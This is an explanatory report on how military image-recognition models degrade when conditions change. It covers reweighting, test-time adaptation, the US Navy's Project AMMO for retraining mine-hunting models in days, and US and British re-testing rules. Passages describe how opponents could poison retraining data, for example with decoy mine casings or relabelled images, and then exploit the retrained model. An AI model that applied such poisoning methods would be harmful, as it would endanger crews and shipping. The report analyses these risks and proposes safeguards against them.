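Suppose 100 of 1,000 training images show snow, but 80 per cent of new images do. Each snowy training image gets a weight of 0.8/0.1, or 8, and each of the others gets 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. The snowy images then account for 80 per cent of the total weight.

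Real images don't divide so neatly into two groups, but developers can estimate the ratio with a classifier that tells old images from new ones, like the one used to detect shift. If the classifier trains on equal numbers of each and gives an image a probability c of being new, the image's weight is c/(1 − c), so an old image with c = 0.8 gets a weight of 4. Developers need no new labels, but they need the original training data and enough computing power to retrain the model.

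Large weights waste data. A common estimate of how many equally weighted images would be as informative is

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

In the example, n_eff is about 155, so the 1,000 weighted images are equivalent to about 155 equally weighted ones. If only 10 of the training images showed snow, each would have a weight of 80, and n_eff would be about 16. One wrong label among those ten would account for 8 per cent of the total training weight.

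Reweighting assumes that P(Y|X) is unchanged and that the old data contain at least some examples of the new conditions. New paint that appears in no training image violates the second assumption, because there are no relevant examples to give more weight to. Captured tanks violate the first, because they look the same but are no longer hostile, and reweighting reinforces the old label. A new camera can also mislead the classifier that supplies the weights. If every new image has a slightly different tint, the classifier can separate old from new perfectly, and the weights then don't show which old images contain the most relevant scenes. Different shifts often occur together, so a unit can't assume that it faces only the kind its method handles.

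The FMoW evidence comes from related methods. Koh and colleagues tested one that gives more weight to the groups of training images the model handles worst and uses no new images. It was 52.1 per cent accurate on later images, slightly below the 53.0 per cent for ordinary training.

*Chaos Is a LADDER* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reweights classifiers instead of images. The researchers train a separate classifier for each earlier year, then compare the general style of the unlabelled new images with that of each year's images. When they average the classifiers' scores, they give the most weight to classifiers from the years with the most similar style. The method assumes that images from years with a similar style should also be classified similarly.

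The method raised accuracy on later images from 46.7 per cent with ordinary training to 50.2 per cent. But giving every year the same weight reached 49.7 per cent without the new images, so they added only about half a point. In the worst region, the method gained less than a point over ordinary training, which is within the variation between runs. A model that Koh and colleagues trained the ordinary way in 2020, using a different network, had scored higher than either.

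The new images were much more useful for identifying wildlife in photos from automatic cameras, where each camera has its own background and lighting. Jiang and colleagues calculated separate weights for each camera's location and reached 61.7 per cent accuracy, against 44.4 with equal weights and 42.3 with ordinary training. But on a measure that counts every species equally, their method scored 11.6 and ordinary training 11.2, so nearly all the improvement over ordinary training was on common species. A military model adapted this way might likewise become much more accurate overall without getting any better at recognising a rare missile launcher.

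### Test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation changes the model while it is in use. The simplest form refreshes the network's normalisation statistics. Many networks rescale their internal numbers at each stage by subtracting a stored mean and dividing by a stored standard deviation:

z = (a − mean) / standard deviation

A network might compute an internal number a that is 14 for images with a tank and 6 for images of empty ground. If half the training images had a tank, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation 4, so the normalized value z is 1 for tanks and −1 for empty ground. Fog then halves a, to 7 for tanks and 3 for empty ground. With the stored training statistics, a tank now gives z = −0.75, close to the −1 that empty ground gave in training. If the network recalculates the statistics from a foggy batch that is half tanks, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation 2. This restores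 z to exactly 1 for tanks and −1 for empty ground, without any labels.

This assumes that the new batch has about the same mix of contents as the training data, so that any change in the statistics comes from the fog. That assumption fails when a drone flies over an empty forest. Suppose half the foggy images of empty ground give 2.9 and half give 3.1. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so half the images now give z = 1, the value for a tank. Similarly, if every image in the batch shows a tank, half of them look like empty ground. Real networks usually also average over positions within each image and combine many such numbers, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

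Small batches are often unrepresentative by chance. If one frame in 20 shows a tank, a batch of 16 independent frames has a 44 per cent chance of showing none. Consecutive frames are even more likely to be alike, so larger batches help only if they cover varied ground. Mixing the new statistics with the stored ones also reduces the risk, but it corrects less of the error caused by fog.

Another form of test-time adaptation makes the model's predictions more decisive. It adjusts some of the network's internal settings to reduce the entropy of its answers:

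H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

Here p_k is the probability the model gives to class k. An answer of 60 per cent "tank" and 40 per cent "no tank" has an entropy of 0.67, a 90/10 split has 0.33, and a certain answer has zero. The method assumes that the model's leading guess is usually right, so strengthening it helps.

The formula doesn't check whether the answer is correct. A model that outputs "no tank" with complete certainty for every image has zero entropy, the best possible score. Researchers call this collapse, and a long run of empty frames pushes the model towards it. In a model as overconfident as Simpson's, reducing the entropy further would mostly strengthen wrong answers. An opponent could also exploit the updates by setting out a row of convincing decoys, which would give the model a series of false "tank" answers to learn from.

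The FMoW results for Pseudo-Label and FixMatch are indirect evidence of this danger, since both methods also learn from guesses that keep changing, though during training. On microscope images of tissue, Pseudo-Label reduced accuracy on a new hospital's slides from 82.0 to 67.7 per cent, while Noisy Student raised it to 86.7.

More recent tests cover models that link images with text, such as CLIP. Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress?*, compared 15 test-time methods on 15 datasets and found that the later methods improved only slightly on the earliest. Methods that raised accuracy often made the models less trustworthy in other respects. The methods also worked poorly with models already fine-tuned for a task. This is a serious limitation for armies, because CLIP needed fine-tuning before it was useful on FMoW.

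*BayesTTA* (2025) notes that methods designed for sudden, severe shifts do badly when conditions change slowly, as they do in satellite images over the seasons. Methods that adjust the model's text prompt are too slow for many uses because they have to process many altered copies of each image, according to *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026).

### Why a model that changes itself is harder to certify

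Testers normally approve a fixed model. They can confirm that a drone carries the version they tested, and anyone investigating a mistake can run the same image through it again. If the model updates itself during a flight, its output depends on the images it has already processed. Two drones can take off with identical models, fly over different valleys and later classify the same vehicle differently.

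Because the model changes during flight, testers would have to approve the updating method and not just one model. They can try only a tiny share of the possible flights. If each of 20 batches of images could show snow, forest or a town, there are 3²⁰ possible sequences, or about 3.5 billion. A test of a few hundred could easily miss a sequence that makes the model collapse. After a mistake, investigators would also need the drone's last settings or a full record of its images, and both may be lost with the drone.

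The more a method can change in the model, the harder it is to certify. The correction for class proportions adds only one adjustable number when there are two classes. Testers could try that number at 1, 5, 20 and 50 per cent, set limits on it, and have the drone record the value it used. The method of Jiang and colleagues changes only the weights on fixed classifiers. Entropy reduction can alter thousands of internal settings at once, and no one can tell from those settings whether the model still recognises a tank.

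Eight of the 15 test-time methods that Sheng and colleagues compared start afresh with each image. Earlier images can't affect later answers, so errors don't build up and investigators need only the image in question. A model that keeps learning could instead return to its approved version after every flight, but it would lose any useful adjustments along with the harmful ones.

Developers could also store a few hundred labelled images on the drone and have it undo any update that lowers accuracy on them. This would catch a model that had begun to label every image "no tank". But the stored images show the old conditions, so the check could reject an update that helps in fog and accept one that makes the model worse at recognising newly painted lorries.

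## Project AMMO: retraining mine-hunting models in days

Retraining a model ashore on labelled data avoids many of the problems of a model that changes itself, because every drone then carries a fixed version that testers can check first. But retraining can take months. Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) is the US Navy's attempt to retrain the models on mine-hunting underwater drones in days.

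The Navy began the project in 2022 with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office in California that brings commercial technology into the armed forces. Five software companies supply the tools for updating models: Arize AI, Domino Data Lab, Fiddler AI, Latent AI and Weights & Biases. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that their first contracts had a ceiling of $7.5 million. According to Edwards's *DIU, Navy Issue Success Memos to 5 Machine Learning Operations Toolset Providers*, other developers, such as Northrop Grumman, SeeByte and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, build the recognition models.

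### Why the same mine looks different in another sea

Side-scan sonar sends pulses of sound out to both sides of the drone and builds a picture from the echoes. A solid object on the seabed appears as a bright patch with a dark shadow behind it, where the sound could not reach. If the object has height h and lies a horizontal distance x from a drone travelling at height H above a flat bottom, the length of the shadow is

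s = hx / (H − h)

When a drone is 5 metres above the bottom, a mine half a metre high and 30 metres away casts a shadow 3.3 metres long. If the mine sinks halfway into the mud, its shadow shrinks to 1.6 metres. A rock half a metre high also casts a 3.3-metre shadow, which the model may have learned to associate with mines.

Alex Campbell, DIU's Navy lead, told Bloomberg that the bottom of the Red Sea looks different from the bottom off Hawaii. Maj. Nick Ksiazek, who led the project, said the same of sand, rock and debris. In a 2023 SBIR call for research proposals, *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, the Navy said its software had been designed for uniform seabeds with little marine life and could not tell targets from the clutter that marine life causes.

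A new seabed mostly causes covariate shift. A harbour with many more fish traps per mine causes label shift, and a mine type the model has never seen is a new class.

### From the drone to a new model

Radio barely travels through sea water, so a submerged drone has to store most of its images until it surfaces. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Fiddler Labs* lists getting data off the vehicle efficiently as one of the pipeline's tasks, along with monitoring, retraining and preparing the model for the vehicle's hardware. Drift monitors can show where the model may be failing.

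The next task is to find out what is new. *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%*, by Fiddler AI, explains that the company's software uses the network's internal numbers for each image to place it on a two-dimensional map, with similar images close together. Arize AI's tool also clusters images, which helps developers identify new targets faster, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *Arize Ai*.

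For example, 400 images from a harbour might form a cluster far from anything in the training set. An analyst opens 20 of them at random, sees a fish trap in each and labels all 400 as fish traps. This saves a lot of work, but if five of the 400 show mines, there is a 77 per cent chance that the analyst sees none of them and all five enter the training data as fish traps.

After retraining, developers have to fit the model onto the drone's small computer. Latent AI's software does this partly by quantising the model, or storing its internal numbers less precisely, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *Latent AI*. Using 8 bits per number instead of 32 cuts the memory needed to a quarter, but each number can then have only 256 different values. Latent AI claims that its software made the models run four times as fast and use 20 per cent less power. Rounding can push a borderline score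 below the reporting threshold, so testers need to check the compressed version as well as the original.

To validate a model, testers compare its reports with a record of what was really there. The 2023 call promised bidders such a test, using the government's own record of the targets, but the test covered only familiar conditions. When a bidder asked about future sensors, the Navy replied that it did not expect the software to work on data it had not been trained on. The Navy therefore needs to retrain its models quickly whenever it changes its equipment.

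The last step is to deliver the new model. Bloomberg reported that the Navy can now send it to a drone that has surfaced, without taking the drone out of the water. Previously, software updates had to wait for hardware maintenance, according to Domino Data Lab's *Mean time to effect* (2026).

### How much faster the updates are

The main result comes from a Navy exercise in autumn 2023, where the tools cut the time to update the models by 97 per cent, according to Edwards's report of DIU's announcement. Verdict (2024) says the time fell from six months to a few days. A 97 per cent cut from six months would leave about five and a half days, which is consistent with Ksiazek's statement to Bloomberg that the time had fallen to less than a week.

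On 17 June 2024, the day of DIU's announcement, Domino Data Lab (2024) said that retraining and deployment each took two weeks. The company now says each takes six days.

| Source | What became faster | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIU, 2024 | Updating | 6 months | A few days | 97% |
| Domino, 2024 | Retraining | 12 months | 2 weeks | 96% |
| Domino, 2024 | Deployment | 6 months | 2 weeks | 92% |
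| Domino, 2026 | Retraining | 12 months | 6 days | 98% |
| Domino, 2026 | Deployment | 6 months | 6 days | 97% |
| Latent AI | Updating | 6 months | A few days | 97%, but also "18x" |

An 18-fold reduction is 94 per cent, not 97, and would leave about ten days. Domino Data Lab's case study *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino* repeats a 2024 sentence about the prototype almost word for word, but changes two weeks to six days. It also credits a Navy commander with a remark that the 2024 release attributed to DIU's director. Domino's later figures could reflect real improvement since 2024, but these discrepancies suggest that the company did not edit its publicity carefully, so DIU's figure is the better one to use.

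In all the accounts, updates now take days or weeks instead of months, but none defines when that period starts. If retraining and deployment happen one after the other, Domino's six days become twelve. The 2023 exercise included collecting sensor data, but if the organisers laid the targets themselves, they already knew the correct labels. In a real minefield, someone has to notice and identify a new mine before the model can be retrained to detect it. If conditions change every 90 days and an update takes six days, the model is out of date about 7 per cent of the time. If finding and labelling the new objects takes another 30 days, the share rises to 40 per cent.

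### From prototype to the Strait of Hormuz

In April 2025 Domino won a $16.5 million production award to lead the work, and the Navy began extending it beyond mines, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push*. A year later the Navy gave the company a follow-on contract worth up to $99.7 million. Stone (2026), in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options to counter Iranian*, links that contract to the effort to clear Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz.

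Domino's chief operating officer, Thomas Robinson, told Stone that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in the strait in a week instead of a year. His example was hypothetical, and a Navy spokesman could not immediately comment. In August 2026 Domino was still citing the six-day cycle but gave no results from the strait.

### Faster updates do not show better detection

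The figures measure how quickly the Navy can change a model, not how many mines the new model finds. The closest thing to a result at sea is Campbell's statement to Bloomberg that the AI tools halved the time needed to search the seabed, shortened missions by two days and freed ten sailors. A model could do all of that while missing more mines than the sailors did. Commodore Shaun Lieb, whose task force used the models, said in Domino's case study that the Navy updated them "while simultaneously remaining confident in their performance", but he didn't say what that confidence was based on.

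None of these accounts gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. The Navy has a good reason to keep such figures secret, since an opponent who knew which mines the drones missed would lay more of them. But without the figures, outsiders cannot tell whether faster updates have made shipping safer.

Small differences in detection rate matter a great deal in mine clearance. If a channel holds 20 mines and a model finds each one independently 90 per cent of the time, the chance that it finds all 20 is 12 per cent. That chance rises to 36 per cent at 95 per cent detection and 82 per cent at 99 per cent detection. Testers also need many mines to demonstrate a high rate. To be 95 per cent confident that the model detects at least 95 per cent of mines, they would need it to find 59 out of 59. The Navy could lay that many dummy mines for an exercise, but probably not for every update on a six-day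 cycle.

### What a fast update can break

Ordinary training reduces a model's error on the images it receives but does nothing to protect what the model learned from earlier ones. Researchers call the resulting loss catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a model has a single adjustable number, w, and its error is (w − 1)² on old mines and (w − 3)² on new ones. Training on the old mines sets w to 1. Training on only the new mines then moves w to 3, and the error on the old mines rises from 0 to 4. With an equal mix of old and new, w settles at 2 and both errors are 1. A real network has millions of such numbers and can often learn both tasks well, but it needs examples of both.

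Mixing old and new images worked well in the satellite tests by Koh and colleagues, where accuracy on older images barely fell. A team in a hurry may be tempted to train only on the new images because that is quicker.

In Robinson's example, forgetting Russian mines would do no harm until the drones returned to the Baltic or someone laid a Russian mine in the strait. The Navy could keep a separate model for each sea, since crews know where their drones are. This would avoid forgetting, but each model would recognise only the mines its developers expected in that sea. The 2023 call was instead for software that would work across all known environments and learn from operators in the field "without affecting prior performance".

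A few new images can also have too much influence. Developers who add 40 images of a new mine to 100,000 old ones may have to give them extra weight so that the model doesn't ignore them. For the new images to make up 10 per cent of the total weight, each must count about 280 times. If one drone recorded all 40 over the same patch of sand in one afternoon, the model may learn to recognise the sand instead of the mine. One wrong label among the new images would do about as much damage as 280 among the old ones.

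Opponents can exploit retraining without breaking into a computer. They could scatter empty mine casings across a shipping lane. Sailors would inspect them, correctly label them harmless and send the images for retraining, and within a week the model would have learned to ignore that shape. The opponents could then lay live mines in the same casings. A partial defence would be to give empty casings their own label, such as "mine-shaped object", so that the drones keep reporting them.

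Someone with access to the training data could do this more directly by relabelling a few dozen images of one type of mine as rock. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* argues that militaries will increasingly attack the data behind their opponents' AI systems, and that mixing military data with commercial and public sources adds to the risk. It describes how US forces nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. That system used signals intelligence and open sources, though the article doesn't say that anyone planted false data. AMMO's drones collect their own sonar images, so the easiest way for an outsider to influence the data may be to change what lies on the seabed.

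### Safeguards that fit into a week

The basic protection is a regression test, in which developers run every new model on a fixed set of labelled recordings that they never use for training. Suppose the old model finds 180 of the 200 mines in the set and the new one finds 174, including 4 that the old one missed but not 10 that the old one found. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that bad among those 14 disagreements would happen by chance about 9 per cent of the time. The testers can't be sure that the new model is worse, but they have a reason to look at the 10 mines that only the old model found.

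Testers also need to break down the results by mine type and seabed, because an overall score can hide that a model has become worse at detecting a rare type of mine. The test becomes weaker if developers keep submitting updates until one passes. If a harmful update has a 5 per cent chance of passing, at least one of ten such updates will pass about 40 per cent of the time. A fixed test set also leaves out mines that appeared after it was assembled, so testers need a second set that they keep adding to.

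Replay reduces forgetting by including old examples in every round of training. Developers don't need to use the whole archive, but they do need examples of every type of mine and seabed, including those no drone has encountered for years.

To deal with bad data, developers need to record where each image came from, which sensor took it, who labelled it and which models were trained on it. If they discover that one day's labels were wrong, they can remove those images and retrain the models. Without such records, they might have to discard months of good data as well. They could also require a second source, such as a diver or a camera, to confirm each new label from contested waters before adding it to the training set.

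A new model can also run beside the old one before anyone relies on it. Both process the same images, but sailors act only on the old model's reports while analysts examine the disagreements. If the models differ on 50 of 10,000 images, analysts check only those 50. This method won't reveal a mine that both models miss. It also delays the update, although developers could run the comparison in a few hours on recordings from earlier missions.

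If an update still goes wrong, the crew can roll back to the previous version, as long as the drone or its support ship has kept a copy. Rolling back restores the model's earlier performance but loses the ability to recognise the new mine. Until developers fix the update, the crew could run both models and check anything that either one detects, though this would produce more false alarms. Developers must also remove the bad data, or the next update will have the same problem.

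The published accounts of AMMO describe some of these protections. Domino mentions access controls and audit records, and Stone reports that the Navy can identify failures in the field and push out corrections. None of the accounts mentions replay, trial running or rollback. These are standard precautions in software or machine learning, so the Navy may well use them, but outsiders can't confirm it.

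### Simulated images of rare mines

Fast retraining doesn't help much if the Navy has only a handful of images of a new mine. The Navy has asked researchers for mine recognition software that can learn from less data, according to Sweetspot's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Techniques for Automated Target Recognition (ATR)*. Engineers can also simulate the missing images. If they know a mine's shape, they can calculate its echo and shadow at any distance, angle or depth in the mud.

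Shaya's radar experiments indirectly support this idea, since his network failed because of missing angles, which simulation can supply. But he warned that simulated radar images differ from real ones. Simulated sonar images may too, because they have to imitate the seabed, the water and the sensor's faults as well as the mine.

If every image of the rare mine is simulated and every image of a rock is real, the model can separate them perfectly by learning even a small difference between simulated and real images. It would score close to 100 per cent on held-back images of the same kind but could miss every real mine. Developers can reduce this risk by simulating rocks and fish traps too, or by inserting both simulated mines and simulated rocks into real sonar images.

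The Navy could test training on simulated images with a common mine for which it already has hundreds of real images. Developers would train one model on simulated images and another on five real ones, then test both on the remaining real images. If the first model found clearly more mines, simulation would be worth trying for mines of which the Navy has only five images. None of the accounts of AMMO describes such a test or specifies whether the project uses simulated data.

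### Whether the method would work on land

Mine-hunting suits rapid retraining for several reasons. The drones usually come back with their data. Many mines stay where the enemy laid them, so a diver can check a label the next day, whereas a tank may move within minutes. The seabed in a given place also tends to change more slowly than a battlefield.

An army could still gain a great deal from faster updates. Drone designs in Ukraine change every six weeks, so cutting the update time from 90 days to six days would leave a model out of date about 14 per cent of the time instead of always. If noticing the change and labelling examples adds two weeks, the share rises to 48 per cent. Labelling would probably slow Ukraine's updates more than collecting data would.

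Retraining is useful only for changes that last longer than the update takes. It can't keep up with fog that lifts by noon or a road that shells destroy overnight. Developers have to prepare for such changes by training the model on varied conditions. Retraining makes much more sense when the enemy uses a new paint pattern for two months.

Broken links make it harder to get data back from drones than to deliver a model to them. A crew can load the latest model by cable before launch, even if jamming later cuts the link. But one-way attack drones may never send back any images, so reconnaissance drones that land after their flights would have to supply most of the training data.

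Equipment that stays in the field is harder to update. A compressed model with 10 million parameters, at 8 bits each, takes about 13 minutes to send over a link that carries 100,000 bits a second. At 32 bits each it takes 53 minutes, during which the enemy may locate the transmitter. Seapower (2024) reports that DIU and the Navy have a separate project for unmanned systems with weak or broken links, and that the project includes retrainable AI models. DIU signed the first agreements in January 2024.

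Until every unit has the update, each report should include the version of the model that produced it. If an update trains the model to recognise a newly painted lorry, headquarters could find the areas that only the old version had searched and search them again with an updated drone.

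## Re-testing rules: who checks a model when conditions change

A navy that can retrain a model in six days still needs someone to decide whether the new version is fit for use. For American weapons, the main rule on this is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, so it doesn't cover Project AMMO's drones if they carry no weapon.

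### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive covers two classes of weapon. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may find and rank potential targets.

If developers change either kind of weapon after its first operational test, testers must check that the change has not degraded critical safety features. The service that owns the weapon must also work with the Pentagon's test and research offices to monitor for changes in the weapon's design or environment that call for more testing.

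Three senior officials must approve larger changes to most autonomous weapons, before development and again before fielding. A change needs this approval if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ "substantially" from what the officials approved before. Before fielding, the officials must also confirm that someone is monitoring for changes in data inputs, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The deputy secretary can waive their review when there is an urgent military need.

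The directive covers much of what goes wrong in the earlier cases, including new decoys and unfamiliar terrain. But it doesn't define "substantially" or specify how often to monitor. Suppose officials approve a weapon for eastern Europe after summer tests. Snow could halve its detection rate, as it reportedly did for Project Maven, but the service that owns the weapon could reasonably argue that it is still being used in the region it was approved for.

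### Software that ranks targets but fires nothing

The directive applies only to weapon systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that this leaves out software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They think this software has escaped scrutiny because a person still makes the final decision, even though the software has already narrowed the choices that person sees.

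The gap is somewhat narrower than it sounds, because the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that point out possible targets to their operators or prioritize selected targets. The directive therefore covers a recognition model inside an armed drone, but probably not the same model on a headquarters server, although its output there could send aircraft to hundreds of places. If developers retrain the model, the directive requires new tests for the drone but apparently none for the server.

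Other guidance may apply to the server. A Pentagon toolkit, Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, tells developers to keep monitoring for drift, changes in operational context and loss of skill among users. Rosen and Anderson-Samways report that the US defence act for fiscal year 2026 set up a team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models, and they want the Pentagon to fund more testing in the meantime.

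They also want to extend the directive to decision-support systems, with a named person accountable for each attack and careful human review of every target the software generates. If a proper review takes an hour, reviewing the Iran campaign's roughly 340 targets a day would take about 43 people working eight-hour shifts. That is a real demand on staff, but a small one for a force fighting a war on that scale. Re-testing the software alone would not have corrected the target record at Minab, because the reported fault there was in the data.

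### Thirty days from public release

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy that put speed first. The memorandum from the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, directs its chief digital and AI office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be deployable within 30 days of public release, and makes this a "primary procurement criterion". The department must be able to deploy models that fast, but the memorandum does not quite order it to field every new one.

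The strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks". Directive 3000.09 is departmental policy, not statute, so the board might be able to waive parts of it. But this isn't stated in the memorandum, and the directive has its own waiver procedure. The under secretary for research and engineering, who oversees standards for developmental testing under the directive, is also responsible for setting up the board.

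A presidential memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, kept the one-month target. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, note that the memorandum makes assurance (checking that AI is reliable and controllable) one of four pillars, but does not make any office responsible for it or direct any money to it. They also report that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and has said nothing since about their status. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell how much faster the department has become.

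### The British rule

The British Ministry of Defence's policy, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024), explicitly covers decision support, unlike the American directive. Its examples include software that recognises objects in surveillance images and tools that develop courses of action.

JSP 936 is built around the operational design domain, the conditions in which testers have shown that a system performs acceptably. Users must monitor the environment to make sure the system stays within those conditions, and must separately monitor its performance. Monitoring performance matters because a model can fail in familiar surroundings, for example when the enemy repaints its lorries. Testers must also show that the system behaves safely when it receives inputs outside its domain. If a system in service behaves unacceptably, the force must stop using it until someone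 at the right level has reviewed it.

Under the policy, testers who have shown how well a model works in one system must analyse and deal with any differences before relying on that result in another. The policy would apply to a British drone with a model trained on Ukrainian video.

The rule requires monitoring at an "appropriate" rate but gives no number. Its cover note describes it as an "ideal end state" because many supporting tools are still in development. Teams that can't meet a requirement may adapt it if they manage the added risk. Each major defence organisation has appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, according to UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*. But the policy's accompanying toolkit was not public in 2025, so outsiders couldn't see what those officers ask teams to measure.

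Either country could fill this gap by including a labelled audit in the terms of each approval and requiring the unit to suspend a model that fails it. The audit could cover 29 objects every three days, as in the earlier example.

### An old model or an untested one

The dispute over speed rests on four premises that both sides could accept:

1. Conditions change, so a model in service gets worse.
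2. An update can restore some of the lost performance.
3. An update can also introduce a fault that only testing would reveal.
4. Testing takes time, and the old model stays in use until it is finished.

Waiting and hurrying can therefore both do harm, and which does more depends on the numbers. Suppose the old model finds 60 per cent of vehicles. A sound update will find 80 per cent, but one update in ten has a hidden fault and finds only 30 per cent. Suppose also that conditions stay the same for 90 days and that a test of any length catches every fault.

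| Policy | Average detection rate over 90 days |
|---|---|
| Keep the old model | 60% |
| Test for 30 days, then field the update if it is sound | 72% |
| Field the update at once and never check it | 75% |
| Test for 5 days, then field the update if it is sound | 77% |
| Field the update at once, find any fault within 10 days and go back to the old model | 78% |

On these numbers, a slow test is worse than no test, which is the main argument for speed. A short test is better than either, even if it catches only half of the faults, because the army then finds about 76 per cent of vehicles on average. Fielding the update at once and checking it in service works best, but it requires analysts who can find a fault within ten days. An army without them would find 75 per cent on average, and in one case in ten it would spend the whole 90 days with a model that finds 30 per cent of vehicles.

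The result also depends on how often updates are faulty. If four in ten were faulty, fielding them unchecked would do no better than keeping the old model. The table also counts only missed vehicles. If a faulty update puts a hospital on a target list and the hospital is struck, going back to the old version won't undo the strike, so the table understates the value of testing in advance for software that recommends targets.

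The Department of War argues in its strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It calls for feedback from operators within days and updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". For recognition models, Ukraine's experience supports this emphasis on speed, since Russian forces may change their equipment every few weeks.

The 30-day target helps much less with that problem, because the 30 days start when a company releases a model, not when conditions change. If the enemy repaints its lorries in March, a commercial model released in April was probably not trained on pictures of the new paint. The newer model may be worth having because it reasons better or makes fewer mistakes, but someone still has to collect and label pictures of the repainted lorries.

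Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon needs to build the staff and facilities to test the models it now adopts, though they say many of the barriers in the old system were overdue for removal. On 1 May, the Pentagon raised the number of companies cleared to supply leading models to its most secret networks from one to eight. If each released a new model every three months, testers would receive 32 a year, or one every 11 days. They add that rushed testing can defeat its own purpose, because when nobody has identified a model's faults, operators stop trusting it and work around it.

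### Approving a range of changes in advance

One way to resolve the conflict is to repeat approval throughout a system's use. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends a continuous cycle in which units that use decision-support systems are certified regularly and share performance figures with data scientists and testers. Certifying the unit tests its people as well as its software, so a good model would still fail if staff accepted all of its outputs without question.

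With regular certification alone, each update would still have to wait for the next check. Medical device regulators address this delay with the predetermined change control plan, which BMJ Future Health (2026) discusses as a way to manage drift. The developer and the regulator agree in advance which changes the developer may make and how to test them. Changes within the plan don't need a new approval.

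For a target recognition model, the plan might allow developers to add labelled pictures of known vehicle types and retrain. They could release the retrained model the same day if its accuracy fell by no more than 2 percentage points for any type in a fixed test. A new class of target, a new sensor or a different kind of neural network would need a full review.

Small permitted losses can add up. Ten updates that each lower the score by 1.5 points would all pass, but together they would lower it by 15 points. The plan should therefore require comparing each update with both the previous version and the one officials originally approved. It should also require updating the test set as the enemy adapts.

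The last part of this approach is a list of approved conditions, and the unit switches the system off outside them. CSET suggests that commanders set the time, place and context in which a unit may use a decision-support system. A model might be approved for daylight, bare ground and heights below 1,500 metres. A crew can check all three before take-off, and the software can check the height during the flight.

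A list of conditions for switching a model off can include only conditions that somebody can observe. It can't cover an enemy disguise that nobody has noticed, so audits are still needed. A strict rule would also let the enemy disable the software, for instance by laying smoke. And even a weak model is useful over ground that no analyst has time to search.

A unit would do better to withdraw some uses of the model before others. In snow, it could keep using the model's detections as tips for an analyst, but stop treating areas without detections as empty and stop letting the model guide a weapon. Ministry of Defence policy allows for this, since developers are expected to consider whether a system outside its domain should shut down safely or keep operating.

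### What language models add

A recognition model usually changes only when its developers install a new version. Language models are harder to keep track of, for several reasons.

A language model learns from text collected up to its knowledge cut-off date. Suppose the cut-off is six months before the model's release, a force installs it 30 days after release, and staff use it for half a year. Its built-in knowledge is about 7 months old on the first day of use and 13 months old on the last. It may give the old location of a headquarters that has moved or name a general who has been replaced. Staff can't fix such an error by correcting a single entry, as they could with an outdated record. They can give the model current documents, but they need to test whether it follows those documents when they contradict what it learned in training.

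Suppliers also replace their models. Kane and Chaudhry cite the HalluLens benchmark, on which leading models invented answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Those results are from 2025 and newer models may do better, but the range shows how much reliability can change when a force switches from one leading model to another. Prompts and safety checks designed around the old model's mistakes may not catch the new model's.

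A model can also give different answers to the same question. If a planning tool overlooks a protected site in one run out of 20, it will pass a single test 95 per cent of the time and ten tests in a row about 60 per cent of the time. Testers have to repeat each test many times and report how often the tool fails.

The variation grows when the model works as an agent, choosing sources and software tools over many steps, because an early choice affects all the later ones. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched a programme of this kind, Agent Network, whose agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) points out that two staffs could give such a system the same problem and receive different plans, even if neither had made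 a mistake.

An agent may also keep notes from earlier work. Richard and colleagues describe a system that maintains a picture of ships at sea and passes it from one watch to the next. The incoming officer receives the system's guesses along with its observations and can't tell them apart. The usual rules don't call for a new test because the software version hasn't changed, but after a month of notes the system may behave differently from the one testers approved.

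### Measuring a normal range of behaviour

Richard and colleagues propose measuring how much a system's behaviour normally varies, then watching for larger changes. Testers give the system the same task many times, with the same model version, settings, tools and starting memory, and record each step as well as the final answer. Once the system is in use, software compares its recent behaviour with this baseline and flags large differences. People then use the logs to find the cause and decide whether the system has drifted or has responded sensibly to new information.

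Suppose an agent consults an average of 6 sources before recommending a target, with a standard deviation of 1. A single recommendation based on 5 sources is ordinary. But the average over 25 separate recommendations should stay between about 5.4 and 6.6, which is within three standard errors of 6 (3 × 1/√25 = 0.6). An average of 5.2 would therefore trigger a flag, even if no single recommendation looked odd.

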